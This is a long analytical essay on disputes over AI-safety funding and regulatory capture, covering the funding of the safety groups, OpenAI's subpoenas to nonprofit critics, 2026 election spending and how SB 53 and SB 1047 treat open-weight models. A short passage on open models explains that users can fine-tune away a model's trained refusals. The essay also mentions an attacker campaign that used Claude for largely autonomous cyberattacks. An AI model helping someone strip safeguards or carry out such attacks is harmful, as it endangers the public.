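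A think tank can therefore lawfully keep its donors secret, and the public learns of a gift only if the donor must or chooses to disclose it. Much of the money that Coefficient directs comes from Good Ventures, the private foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, which must list its grants. Coefficient also publishes grants on its website, and Longterm Wiki has indexed more than 2,600 of them across all causes. Weiss-Blatt could draw her map largely because the main donors disclose so much. The list may still be incomplete, since Coefficient decides what goes on its website, and a 501(c)(4) on the safety side can withhold its donors' names just as one on the industry's side can.

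Weiss-Blatt has better evidence of concealment, but it concerns the movement's priorities, not its donors. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, she collected posts in which effective altruists discussed presenting global poverty to the public and discussing AI only with people already involved. One came from Scott Alexander, who later wrote the longest defense of the AI companies' sincerity. In 2015 he argued that people like him "should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces." Some recruits said at the time that they felt misled.

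The posts give Sacks little support. Their writers published them on open forums and thought that talking about AI risk would put people off, which is an odd belief if the fear was a sales pitch.

### One large funder and many groups

In a mild reply to Fortune, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson said that technology had "drastically improved human well-being," that AI had enormous potential but also posed "some unprecedented risks," and that leaders across the political spectrum agreed. The organization supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on those risks. The spokesperson answered the "doomer" label but did not address whether one donor should supply so much of a field's money.

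Matthew Adelstein, a 21-year-old student who writes a well-known blog on effective altruism, addressed that more directly, telling Fortune that the network was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt made out. Weiss-Blatt considers it a top-down movement, not a grassroots one. Both may be right, since groups can share a funder without taking orders from it. People in this network can also disagree sharply, as when safety advocates attacked Anthropic over its draft federal bill, a year after many of them had defended the company.

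There is some evidence of coordination, though. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, a Techdirt review of a 2026 documentary, Weiss-Blatt pointed out that FLI had given $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the tech industry, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned with existential risk. The center's co-founder Tristan Harris appears in the film as someone midway between the doomers and the optimists, and viewers could have judged him better if they had known about the grant. Spending half a million dollars on a common message is ordinary in politics, but it does mean the groups were less fragmented than Adelstein suggested.

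Adelstein also argued that a rich person's belief in a danger "isn't an argument against it." He is right, because who funds research on a danger doesn't determine whether it is real. But funding can affect which dangers get studied and how often the public hears about them, so it is a reason to look harder at the evidence that funded groups produce.

A donor's investments are a more serious concern than a donor's wealth. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, so in principle they could profit from rules that favored it. Macroscopic Ventures, a nonprofit that gave away about $30 million in 2025, also invested in Anthropic's first two large funding rounds, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. It has also funded the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), where Charlie Bullock works. Bullock warned that Anthropic's draft bill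 would produce cheap and undemanding audits, so at least in his case, a grant from an Anthropic investor did not secure support for the bill.

The financial ties are likely to get stronger. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan observed that outside scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on the companies' value. A nonprofit in that position might hesitate to support a rule that could drive down their share prices.

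Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who refused to promise not to criticize the company, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that helping AI companies is not why safety advocates raise the alarm. But he also saw a "real risk" that many were "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them badly. If so, philanthropic money would make the rules too weak, and startups would have little to fear from it.

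### Who pays the forecasters

In October 2025, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan asked why organizations like Open Philanthropy fund most of the people who forecast when advanced AI will arrive, and why the forecasters don't come from a broader range of backgrounds. Mowshowitz replied in *AI #138 Part 2*, treating the two questions as separate matters.

Mowshowitz answered the objection about funding by saying that nobody else wants to pay. He would have liked the federal government to subsidize prediction markets and have a forecasting department, but he noted that it had instead cut the closest thing it had to one, in his view, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. This is a reasonable explanation of why the funding is concentrated. Still, a funder who believes that powerful AI is near will tend to choose forecasters who find that plausible, and the published forecasts will then lean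 one way even if every forecaster is honest.

On the choice of people, Mowshowitz asked why anyone would want physics models from people who aren't physicists. He said researchers had tried bringing in outsiders, in experiments with superforecasters, and called the results "Obvious Nonsense." But he admitted that he and his allies would have been "shouting it from the rooftops" if the superforecasters had given a 50 percent chance of doom, so their much lower numbers had to count for something. Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded more, agreeing that forecasting projects had not always drawn on a wide enough range of expertise.

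Krishnan had also urged safety groups to engage with people who see AI differently, and named three. The first was Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who argues that AI is a normal technology. Mowshowitz replied that Open Philanthropy had funded Narayanan with $863,143. Open Philanthropy lists a grant of that amount to Princeton for a project, led by Narayanan, to measure how well AI can do AI research and development.

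It is a good answer to the suggestion that the funder pays only believers, but it was one grant, equal to about half of 1 percent of what the organization committed in 2024. The funder also chose the topic, which is central to its own fears about self-improving AI. Mowshowitz was less welcoming to Weiss-Blatt, another person on Krishnan's list. He accused her of arguing in bad faith and said he saw no use in engaging with her.

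### Did the money make Americans distrust AI?

Sacks cited two poll results as evidence that the funding had worked. In China, 83 percent of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States.

Attributing those numbers to "propaganda money" means assuming that Americans would feel roughly as the Chinese do without the donors' money. China differs from the United States in its recent economic growth, its censorship of the press and much else, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of donations. Other rich democracies are a better comparison. Sacks's figures match those in Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which took them from an Ipsos survey about products and services that use AI. In that survey, 40 percent of Canadians and 36 percent of Dutch respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks. The Netherlands was slightly more skeptical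 than the United States, where the donors had concentrated their lobbying.

The trend also weakens Sacks's argument. The American figure rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2024, while safety funding was growing. It might have risen further without the funding, but the poll provides no evidence that a campaign against AI succeeded.

If donors had created the distrust, Americans would probably also share the donors' worries. Adelstein told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI. Weiss-Blatt, a researcher Sacks relied on, also thinks the campaign's main message failed. In an article summarized in Reletter's *AI PANIC*, she wrote that "human extinction" narratives had "failed to resonate"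 with the public.

Polls on liability also showed that the public wanted stricter rules than a leading safety advocate did. Mowshowitz discussed results in which large majorities of almost every group wanted AI companies to be legally liable for a wide range of harms, including harm from bad advice. He opposed such a rule because he thought it could make chatbots impossible to offer.

Safety groups have since become better at reaching people, so the argument is weaker for later years. Videos on the British nonprofit ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, but a single paid collaboration with another YouTuber got 1.6 million. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley supported online creators on condition that 60 percent of their output during the program dealt with AI's effects on society, which could mean jobs as well as extinction. A campaign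 about jobs could increase distrust without convincing any of its audience that AI will kill them. But these efforts were too new and too small to explain how Americans answered a survey in 2024.

### What the accusers stood to gain

Several people answered Sacks by pointing to his friends' business ties. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that a handful of Peter Thiel's business associates and executives from Andreessen Horowitz and Scale AI "literally occupy every key AI position" in the US government while lecturing others about regulatory capture. "Every" is an exaggeration, but the description fits three of the most senior officials. Sacks worked with Thiel at PayPal and co-founded the venture firm Craft Ventures. Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had worked for Thiel's investment firm and then for Scale AI, which supplies training data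 to AI developers.

Sacks's own holdings drew the most attention. On November 30, 2025, the New York Times reported that he had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI that his policies could help. Federal law normally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the White House had given Sacks two ethics waivers, which are allowed when the government judges that the interest is too small to affect the official's integrity. Sacks called the article a "nothing burger" and said he had disproved the reporters' accusations before they published. His spokeswoman said he had followed the rules for special government employees and had no conflict of interest.

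A waiver makes the work lawful, but the financial interest remains. Someone with stakes in hundreds of AI companies will usually do better if regulation is light, and he may also sincerely believe that light regulation is good for the country. Defenders of Anthropic make the same argument about Amodei when they say that he can profit from a safety rule and still mean what he says about safety.

The theory of capture applies to deregulation too. Carpenter calls it "corrosive" capture when an industry gets rules weakened or removed against the public interest. Mowshowitz came close to accusing Sacks of this, writing that Sacks wanted to prevent any rules from applying to AI and calling it the "classic tech venture capitalist playbook." To prove it, Mowshowitz would have to meet the same standard as Sacks, including showing that investors intended the result and helped cause it. A list of 449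 holdings establishes only a motive, as does Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic.

Pointing out the accusers' interests gives listeners a reason not to treat Sacks and his allies as neutral officials looking after startups, but it doesn't show that Anthropic is innocent. Two groups of investors can try to bend the same law in opposite directions, and if both partly succeed, both harm the public.

Mowshowitz's response to AB 1064, California's stricter bill on children's chatbots, illustrates why an argument's backers don't settle whether it is right. Andreessen Horowitz's lobbyists and several trade groups fought the bill in 2025. Two of the groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying on California bills in the first half of the year. Mowshowitz read the bill and found that its definition of a companion chatbot covered ChatGPT and that no company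 might be able to meet its standard. He concluded that the lobbyists had an obvious interest and that "here they seem right." He also remarked on how small the sums were for an issue of this size.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Much larger sums went into the 2026 midterms. The main industry group was Leading the Future, a super PAC that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Sacks later started his own AI super PAC. On the other side, safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million by mid-October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026).

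| Money | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, August 2025 | Over $100 million | Commitments at launch |
| Leading the Future, end of June 2026 | Over $31 million | Cash it still had |
| Safety groups and donors, October 2026 | $48 million | Spending on candidates of both parties |
| Guardrails Alliance, October 2026 | $11.7 million | Money raised by one safety group, which the $48 million partly includes |
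| Anthropic, February 2026 | $20 million | One gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards |

These figures measure different things, so we can't use them to tell which side spent more. They do show that neither side was the underdog it sometimes claimed to be. Curi reported that the industry side had spent less than its opponents expected. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because OpenAI staff revolted. Some of the safety money also came from people at AI companies, including an OpenAI researcher whose donation in effect opposed Brockman, his company's president.

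Part of the safety side's spending was a response to the industry's. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began donating after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising. He feared a repeat of 2024, when the cryptocurrency industry's money influenced what most candidates would say about regulating crypto. Leading the Future said that an AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate and that anyone serious about safety should build a broad coalition. It had supported more than 25 Republicans and more than 15 Democrats.

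Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit focused on fairness and accountability, thought the money on both sides had done damage. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that policymakers now saw AI safety as something to embrace or resist, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention.

Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action supports Sacks's accusation more than any foundation grant does. Philanthropists may have mixed motives, but here a company that would have to obey the rules was paying to elect people who would write them. In Yandle's terms, the possible bootlegger was openly funding the Baptists. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) and could have kept the gift secret, but Anthropic announced it. An accuser would still need to show that the candidates helped by the gift favored rules that burden Anthropic's rivals more than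 Anthropic. The gift came four months after Sacks made his accusation, so it can't have caused the state bills or the public distrust he was describing in 2025.

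## Replies to OpenAI's claims about rival funders

In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers and executives suggested that nonprofits criticizing the company might be working for its competitors, either Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, or Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Sacks, by contrast, thought that rich believers were paying for the safety movement.

Evidence could settle OpenAI's charge more easily than Sacks's, because payments and most messages leave records. In Yandle's story, the bootleggers and the Baptists need never meet, but OpenAI was suggesting that a rival had paid some of the safety advocates.

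OpenAI had reason to expect trouble from Musk. He co-founded it in 2015, left in 2018 and sued it in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission as it moved towards a for-profit structure. Early in 2025 he led a group that offered to buy it. According to Reuters' *OpenAI urges California, Delaware to investigate Musk's 'anti-competitive behavior'* (2026), OpenAI itself said in a court filing that Musk had tried to bring Zuckerberg into the offer but that Zuckerberg had not joined.

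OpenAI began as a charity, and many nonprofits argued that its restructuring would take assets that belonged to the public. Encode was also campaigning for SB 53. A competitor stood to gain much more from the campaign against the restructuring, because stopping it would have hurt only OpenAI. SB 53 places the same duties on every large frontier developer, including any that Musk or Zuckerberg controls, so it would have been a poor way for either man to raise OpenAI's costs.

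### Who received the subpoenas

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. In a US federal lawsuit, a party's lawyers can send one to people outside the case without first asking the judge, and the recipients can object. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, counted at least seven nonprofits that by October 20, 2025 had disclosed subpoenas from OpenAI connected to Musk's lawsuit.

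| Recipient | What it had done | What OpenAI wanted besides links to Musk or Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit and campaigned for SB 53 | All its funders, and its documents on OpenAI's governance and on SB 53 |
| The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies | Published a critical report on OpenAI and organized an open letter | All its funders, and its documents on OpenAI's governance and investors |
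| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | Campaigned against the restructuring | All its funders, and its documents on OpenAI's governance and two other California bills |
| Ekō, a campaign group | Campaigned to keep OpenAI a nonprofit | All its funders, and its documents on OpenAI's governance |
| San Francisco Foundation | Asked California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets | Anything connected to OpenAI's structure and governance |
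| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | Campaigned on large-scale risks from AI | Material that its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, called "quite broad" |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) | Supported a California bill that could have hindered the restructuring | Its funding |

Encode had the clearest connection to the lawsuit. It had filed an amicus brief, in which someone outside a case advises the court, arguing that blocking the restructuring would be in the public interest. According to *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, the court accepted this brief but refused one from former OpenAI employees because theirs contained factual claims and did not help with the legal issues.

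Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, pointed out that The Midas Project, LASST and Ekō had filed no such brief. Like Encode, they had campaigned publicly against the restructuring. Page had worked with several of the groups on one of these campaigns, but anyone can check the court's docket to see who filed.

### Nine requests to Encode

OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode, which had three full-time employees, and another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at his home in August 2025. Calvin described them on X on October 10, after Newsom signed SB 53. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded by publishing the list of nine requests, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #15*.

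Five of the nine requests were about dealings with Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or FLI. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk had helped to start Encode or given it money, and whether he, Meta, Zuckerberg or FLI had coordinated with it. The other four requests were not limited to those parties. They covered any bid to buy OpenAI, every donor to Encode with the date and amount of each gift, all documents about OpenAI's governance, and all documents about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI."

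OpenAI had some reason to request a full list of Encode's donors. A rival could hide a gift by sending it through another organization, and Encode might not know where the money came from, so OpenAI would learn more from a full list than from asking about Musk. But a full list would also expose donors who have nothing to do with him, and Page argued that nobody has a general legal right to know who funds their critics.

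The request about SB 53 is much harder to defend. It sought Calvin's private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees while the legislature was still debating the bill, which included protections for whistleblowers. If an OpenAI employee had spoken to Encode in confidence about safety problems, complying could have identified the employee. Messages between Encode and a state senator would also have revealed Encode's lobbying plans to a company that wanted the bill changed.

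### Kwon's explanation

Kwon argued that Encode had prompted the subpoena by joining the case. He wrote that Encode was one of the first outside groups to file in support of Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding. He said that a safety group siding with Musk "raises legitimate questions about what is going on," and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI. He called the subpoena "a routine step in litigation" and said it was not an accusation against anyone.

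Kwon answered the complaint about SB 53 by saying that "all documents" is standard language, which lawyers on each side negotiate down. He also said OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only commented on harmonizing it with other standards. He said that sheriff's deputies often deliver legal papers part-time and that the one who came to Calvin's door had called ahead. Calvin told Field he was so surprised that he gave the deputy a fist bump.

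OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the advocacy groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. She wanted to know whether their backers owned shares in OpenAI's competitors.

Kwon's first point holds only if a safety group had no reason of its own to agree with Musk, which was plainly false. Opposition to the restructuring went far beyond Musk's friends. In April 2025, more than 50 organizations petitioned California's attorney general to protect up to $300 billion of OpenAI's charitable assets, according to San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, wrote that most people who work on AI safety were skeptical of the change. Page joked that he expected OpenAI to next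 subpoena Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, who had also filed a brief in the case.

Kwon and his critics may have meant different things by disclosure. Page said Encode's brief included information about who had funded its work on the case, but that would not identify all of Encode's donors. Kwon was probably right that Encode's disclosure was incomplete, but the same is true of many charities, which don't have to name their donors.

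Mowshowitz accepted that companies routinely send subpoenas but thought the scope of OpenAI's was extraordinary for a group that had only filed an amicus brief. Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered such cases for 20 years, had never heard of a company behaving this way. He called the tactics "scorched-earth," a description the AI researcher Richard Ngo thought extremely hyperbolic. Lee also suggested a more innocent explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and not supervised them. Kwon could have given that explanation and apologized, but he defended the requests.

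His claim that OpenAI did not oppose SB 53 is also misleading. During negotiations over the bill, OpenAI asked Newsom's office to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's AI code of practice. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports Calvin's view that this could have exempted OpenAI and other major developers from the main requirements. The change would have removed much of the law for the companies the law was meant to cover, even if a company can call it harmonization.

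### What Encode and The Midas Project replied

Calvin wrote that Musk did not fund Encode, had no part in SB 53 and had never spoken to anyone at Encode. He would have accepted that a question about Musk might be asked in good faith, but he thought OpenAI had used the lawsuit as a pretext "to intimidate their critics and imply that Elon is behind all of them." Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, took a gentler tone in The Decoder. She said Encode respected OpenAI and wanted its mission to succeed, and called any suggestion that Encode had other motives "false and a distraction."

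Tyler Johnston had even less to do with Musk's case. He was the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which took in less than $75,000 in the year before the subpoenas. If Musk was paying for it, Johnston said, "he'd have to be very thrifty about it." He said he would have told OpenAI about his funding if it had asked. Instead, it demanded what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organization and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring.

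Kwon replied that some groups, including The Midas Project, had been "suddenly newly formed" after Musk sued. Johnston answered that his group was 19 months old. Landymore quotes the exchange in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*. Johnston's answer doesn't fully rebut Kwon, because 19 months before October 2025 was March 2024, and Musk sued in 2024 too. But OpenAI's own departing staff were also criticizing its conduct that year, so a new watchdog had reason to scrutinize the company without any help from Musk.

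Johnston's record on xAI is better evidence. His group, The Midas Project, had written that Musk ran xAI so badly that it made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison." Page said that Encode, LASST and Ekō had also publicly criticized Musk. Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which was not one of the seven known subpoena recipients. He said in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) that much of the safety community was critical of xAI's safety practices, and that OpenAI meant to silence its critics and discourage other nonprofits from joining them.

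A competitor secretly funding groups to damage OpenAI might tolerate some criticism of his own company as cover, but he would gain little if they told the public it was worse than OpenAI.

The subpoenas had costs whether or not OpenAI intended to intimidate anyone, which nobody outside the company can show. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. He found it "really hard" to see how the demands were relevant to the lawsuit, and compared them with Musk's own lawsuits against nonprofits that criticized his social network, X.

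After the subpoenas, Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, and every insurer he approached refused him. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. This is Johnston's account alone, and an insurer might hesitate to cover any tiny organization that accuses rich companies of misconduct. But seeing a client's name in a lawsuit between billionaires could be enough for an insurer to decline, even if it didn't believe the accusation.

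### The San Francisco Foundation, FLI and CANI

Judith Bell, chief impact officer of the San Francisco Foundation, said the foundation had met OpenAI's representatives months before the subpoena and told them it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. She called the subpoena "clearly a fishing expedition" to find out the foundation's strategy on the restructuring. OpenAI was entitled to doubt her account, but the foundation, as a charity, had an obvious motive to protect charitable assets.

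OpenAI had a better reason to ask about FLI, because Musk had donated to it. He gave FLI $10 million for AI safety research in 2015, shortly before he helped found OpenAI, so the gift can hardly have been part of a plan against the company. Vitalik Buterin's later donation was also more than 60 times as large. Still, Musk's gift made it reasonable to ask whether he had given more recently. OpenAI sent a subpoena to FLI's president, Max Tegmark, in August 2025 and one to the institute on October 2. It also named FLI alongside Musk, Meta and Zuckerberg in its requests to Encode, so it evidently considered FLI a possible go-between, but an old donation to FLI isn't evidence of who funded Encode.

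CANI was the least transparent of the groups. It supported AB 501, a California bill that, before legislators amended it, would have blocked OpenAI's conversion. In July 2025 OpenAI complained to the state's political ethics regulator that CANI had broken lobbying laws and had hidden ties to Musk, according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025). A complaint to the regulator is the ordinary way to find out whether a lobbying group has broken disclosure rules, unlike a demand for Encode's messages about SB 53.

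The public evidence for a link to Musk was thin. One clue was that CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, told the San Francisco Standard that they named the company after the street, which was once called Tesla Street.

According to *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links* (2025), CANI described itself as a grassroots organization and named two of its funders, Harvard law professor Larry Lessig and the family of Suchir Balaji, an OpenAI engineer and whistleblower who died in 2024. Balaji's family disputed the police finding of suicide and had appealed to Musk to look into it. That appeal connected one funder to Musk, but the family had its own reasons to oppose OpenAI. CANI's denial is weaker than Encode's because naming two funders doesn't rule out others.

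### Dissent inside OpenAI

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticized the subpoenas on X the same day Calvin described them. He wrote, "this doesn't seem great," and said he was speaking for himself and "possibly" risking his career.

Achiam agreed with Kwon that Musk was "certainly out to get us," but argued that OpenAI could fight him on public information and debate SB 53 productively without becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one." He compared the episode to the crisis over the non-disparagement agreement that Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign. OpenAI had corrected that mistake, and Achiam thought the lesson was that even seeming to target "the little guy" could destroy public trust. He commended Calvin for speaking up.

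Achiam's dissent is useful because he accepted OpenAI's main premise and had strong incentives to stay quiet, but still thought the subpoenas were the wrong method. He did not claim to know whether any nonprofit had taken Musk's money. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, suspected that almost nobody at the company had known about the subpoenas.

### What the court did

The court became impatient with OpenAI's search for evidence before most of the public had heard of it. A judge had allowed OpenAI to investigate Musk's attempts to acquire it, but in August 2025 the court reconsidered after seeing how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening." That month a magistrate judge blocked further discovery (the stage when each side gathers evidence) into Musk's $97.4 billion offer and any role Meta or Zuckerberg had in it. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's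 Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that the judge found those questions would have to wait.

Calvin cited the judge's rebuke in his own defense, though he acknowledged that it concerned OpenAI's conduct more broadly. The rebuke was not a ruling on the demands to Encode, but it removed much of the basis for one of the nine requests, which was about the same offer.

Encode told OpenAI that Musk did not fund it, objected to sharing its private communications, and handed over nothing. Kwon's account is compatible with this, since he said Encode's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to respond about the rest. Calvin said OpenAI never replied to the objection, which is odd if the broad wording was only an opening position for negotiation. If OpenAI thought the refusal was unjustified, it could have asked the judge to order compliance. Kwon wrote instead that most of OpenAI's questions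 remained unanswered and that "discovery is now closed, and that's that." Johnston also avoided producing everything OpenAI had asked for.

OpenAI also had a more direct source in two of Musk's close associates, Jared Birchall and Shivon Zilis, whom its lawyers had subpoenaed and whose names also appear in the requests to Encode. According to MLex (2025), OpenAI complained in September 2025 that the two had not complied, and they admitted delays in collecting some texts and emails but said they were making progress. The delays give OpenAI some excuse for looking elsewhere, but they don't explain why it needed Encode's correspondence with legislators, which Musk's associates would have had no reason to possess.

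OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the same month the subpoenas became widely known. In April 2026 it urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to consider investigating "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk and his associates, and the trial began later that month. Apart from Musk's old gift to FLI, no payments from him or Meta to the seven groups, and no messages showing that they coordinated, appear to have become public by late 2026. Because the groups refused to open their files, the lack of public evidence can't prove their innocence. But OpenAI was in court against Musk and had a strong reason to publicize any secret payment it found.

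## Replies about open models and open research

Sacks and his allies also argued that lawmakers who believed the talk of catastrophe would stop developers from publishing model weights, and that customers would then have to buy access from a few closed companies, such as Anthropic.

### LeCun's accusation

In November 2025, according to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who is not worried about AI catastrophe, accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to scare people into supporting rules that would shut out open-source competitors. Anthropic had just reported an espionage campaign in which, by its account, AI carried out cyberattacks with almost no human oversight. Senator Chris Murphy responded to the report by calling for tougher regulation.

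The campaign was an odd argument for restricting open models, because the attackers had used Claude, which is closed. But it also showed an advantage of closed models, since Anthropic could close the attackers' accounts. Nobody could have cut them off from a model running on their own machines.

LeCun had held this view for years. In 2023 he accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry," as Futurism reported. He feared that if governments regulated open-source AI, a few American and Chinese companies would control the technology. Like Amodei, he has been consistent, which is evidence of sincerity, but has also had a commercial interest. LeCun worked for Meta, which released its Llama models openly, and then founded AMI Labs, an open-source company that raised €1 billion in a day, according to TechCentral.ie.

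In January 2026 LeCun said that governments should regulate the deployment of AI and leave research and development alone, because rules on research create "regulatory capture by big tech" (CFA Institute, 2026). This distinction works well for a bank that uses AI to approve loans, but it is harder to apply to a developer that publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then deploy the model and the developer may never learn who did.

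### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

People use a closed model by sending requests to the developer's servers. The developer can filter those requests, watch for misuse, suspend an account or quickly replace the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets its parameters but not the filters on the developer's servers. The model may still refuse dangerous requests because it was trained to, but the person who downloaded it can train it further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing.

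If an open model is found to be dangerous after release, the developer can publish a safer version but can't delete the copies already on other people's computers. A regulator can let a company release a closed model and order changes later if it causes harm. With an open model, the regulator has to act before release, when there is the least evidence of danger. Supporters value open models for the same reason, since no company can decide who uses them or take them away.

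Ó hÉigeartaigh was "partly sympathetic" to the complaint that safety advocates had been too hostile to open models. In an exchange reproduced in *AI #138 Part 2*, he thought it reasonable to say that AI might at some point be too powerful to release openly, but wrote that it was "not at all clear to me where that point is." Mowshowitz replied that such a point obviously exists. He thought the harder question was how much uncertainty about having reached it justifies holding back a release, since a release cannot be reversed.

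That concession matters because restricting models too early has real drawbacks and no safety benefit. The question had become more urgent by July 2026. A cybersecurity firm said that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, equaled Anthropic's restricted Mythos. Fortune (2026) doubted this because GLM-5.2 seemed able to find many of the same software flaws but not to combine them into working attacks without help. Fortune still expected an open model to be able to do so within months.

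### How SB 53 treats an open developer

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) neither exempts open models nor places a special burden on them. It defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software," which covers publishing weights as well as selling access.

| Subject | Closed developer | Open developer |
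|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Publish it by the time customers get access | Publish it by the time the weights are available |
| Conditions on use | List any that generally apply, such as terms of service | List any that generally apply, such as license terms |
| Security of weights (large developers) | Explain how it protects unreleased weights | Same, but nothing to explain about weights it has released |
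| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days of discovering one | Same, though it will probably discover fewer |
| Shutting down copies | No duty | No duty |

Under the security rule, large developers only have to explain how they protect their unreleased weights from unauthorized copying. This matters a lot to open developers, who couldn't sensibly explain how they protect weights they have already released. Similarly, the period for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, so the law doesn't require an open developer to track every copy of its model.

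Two provisions of SB 53 could still cause problems for open developers. The law forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company might violate it by promoting its model's refusals without mentioning that users can remove them. The law also excludes risks from information that is already public, but only if people can get it from a source "other than a foundation model." An open developer therefore can't defend a dangerous release by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same answers.

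Neither provision would stop a release, which is good evidence against the claim that the laws Anthropic backed were designed to eliminate open models. SB 53 also requires the state to consider the views of the "open-source community" when it reviews the law's definitions each year.

### The stronger case against SB 1047

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, added to critics' worries. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote that the bill's "kill switch" would effectively destroy open-source AI. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten reproduced an article that called her claim false and pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz had backed her billion-dollar startup.

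The bill's liability rule was a more serious problem for open developers. Alexander defended it with an example in which Meta trains a model and al-Qaeda adapts it for terrorism. Governor Newsom seemed to want to regulate the use of models rather than the models themselves, and Alexander asked whether anyone expected al-Qaeda to comply with California's rules. In his example, Meta would be the only party the law could reach before an attack.

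Alexander's argument is sound but incomplete, because the rule would have burdened open developers more than closed ones. A closed developer can reduce its legal risk by monitoring customers and withdrawing a faulty model, while an open developer would have to worry about what strangers might do with its model years later. SB 1047 required only reasonable care, so a careful developer might have won in court, but its lawyers could easily have advised against publishing the weights.

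This burden came from SB 1047, a bill sponsored by safety groups including the Center for AI Safety and Encode Justice (now Encode). The leading closed companies OpenAI and Google opposed it, as did Meta, and Anthropic's support was mild. The critics were right that the safety movement was willing to make open releases riskier for developers, but most of the companies that might have profited from the bill fought it. SB 53 left out the liability rule.

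### A public computing cluster without public money

Defenders of SB 53 could also point to CalCompute, the law's plan for a public cloud computing cluster. University researchers rarely have enough computing power to train or test large models, so a public cluster would make them less dependent on the companies they study. Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit that wanted the benefits of AI to be widely shared, came up with the idea and co-sponsored SB 1047, which also included it. According to a California Legislature analysis, Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53 alongside Encode and the Secure AI Project.

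SB 53 called for a 14-member consortium to plan the CalCompute cluster and report to the legislature by January 1, 2027, but it did not build or fund the cluster. Even the consortium provision would take effect only if the legislature provided money. In 2026, *Primary Documents*, a page by the pro-cluster campaign group California Compute, noted that the legislature had not yet done so. The initiative was then missing from the state budget after a review in May, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026).

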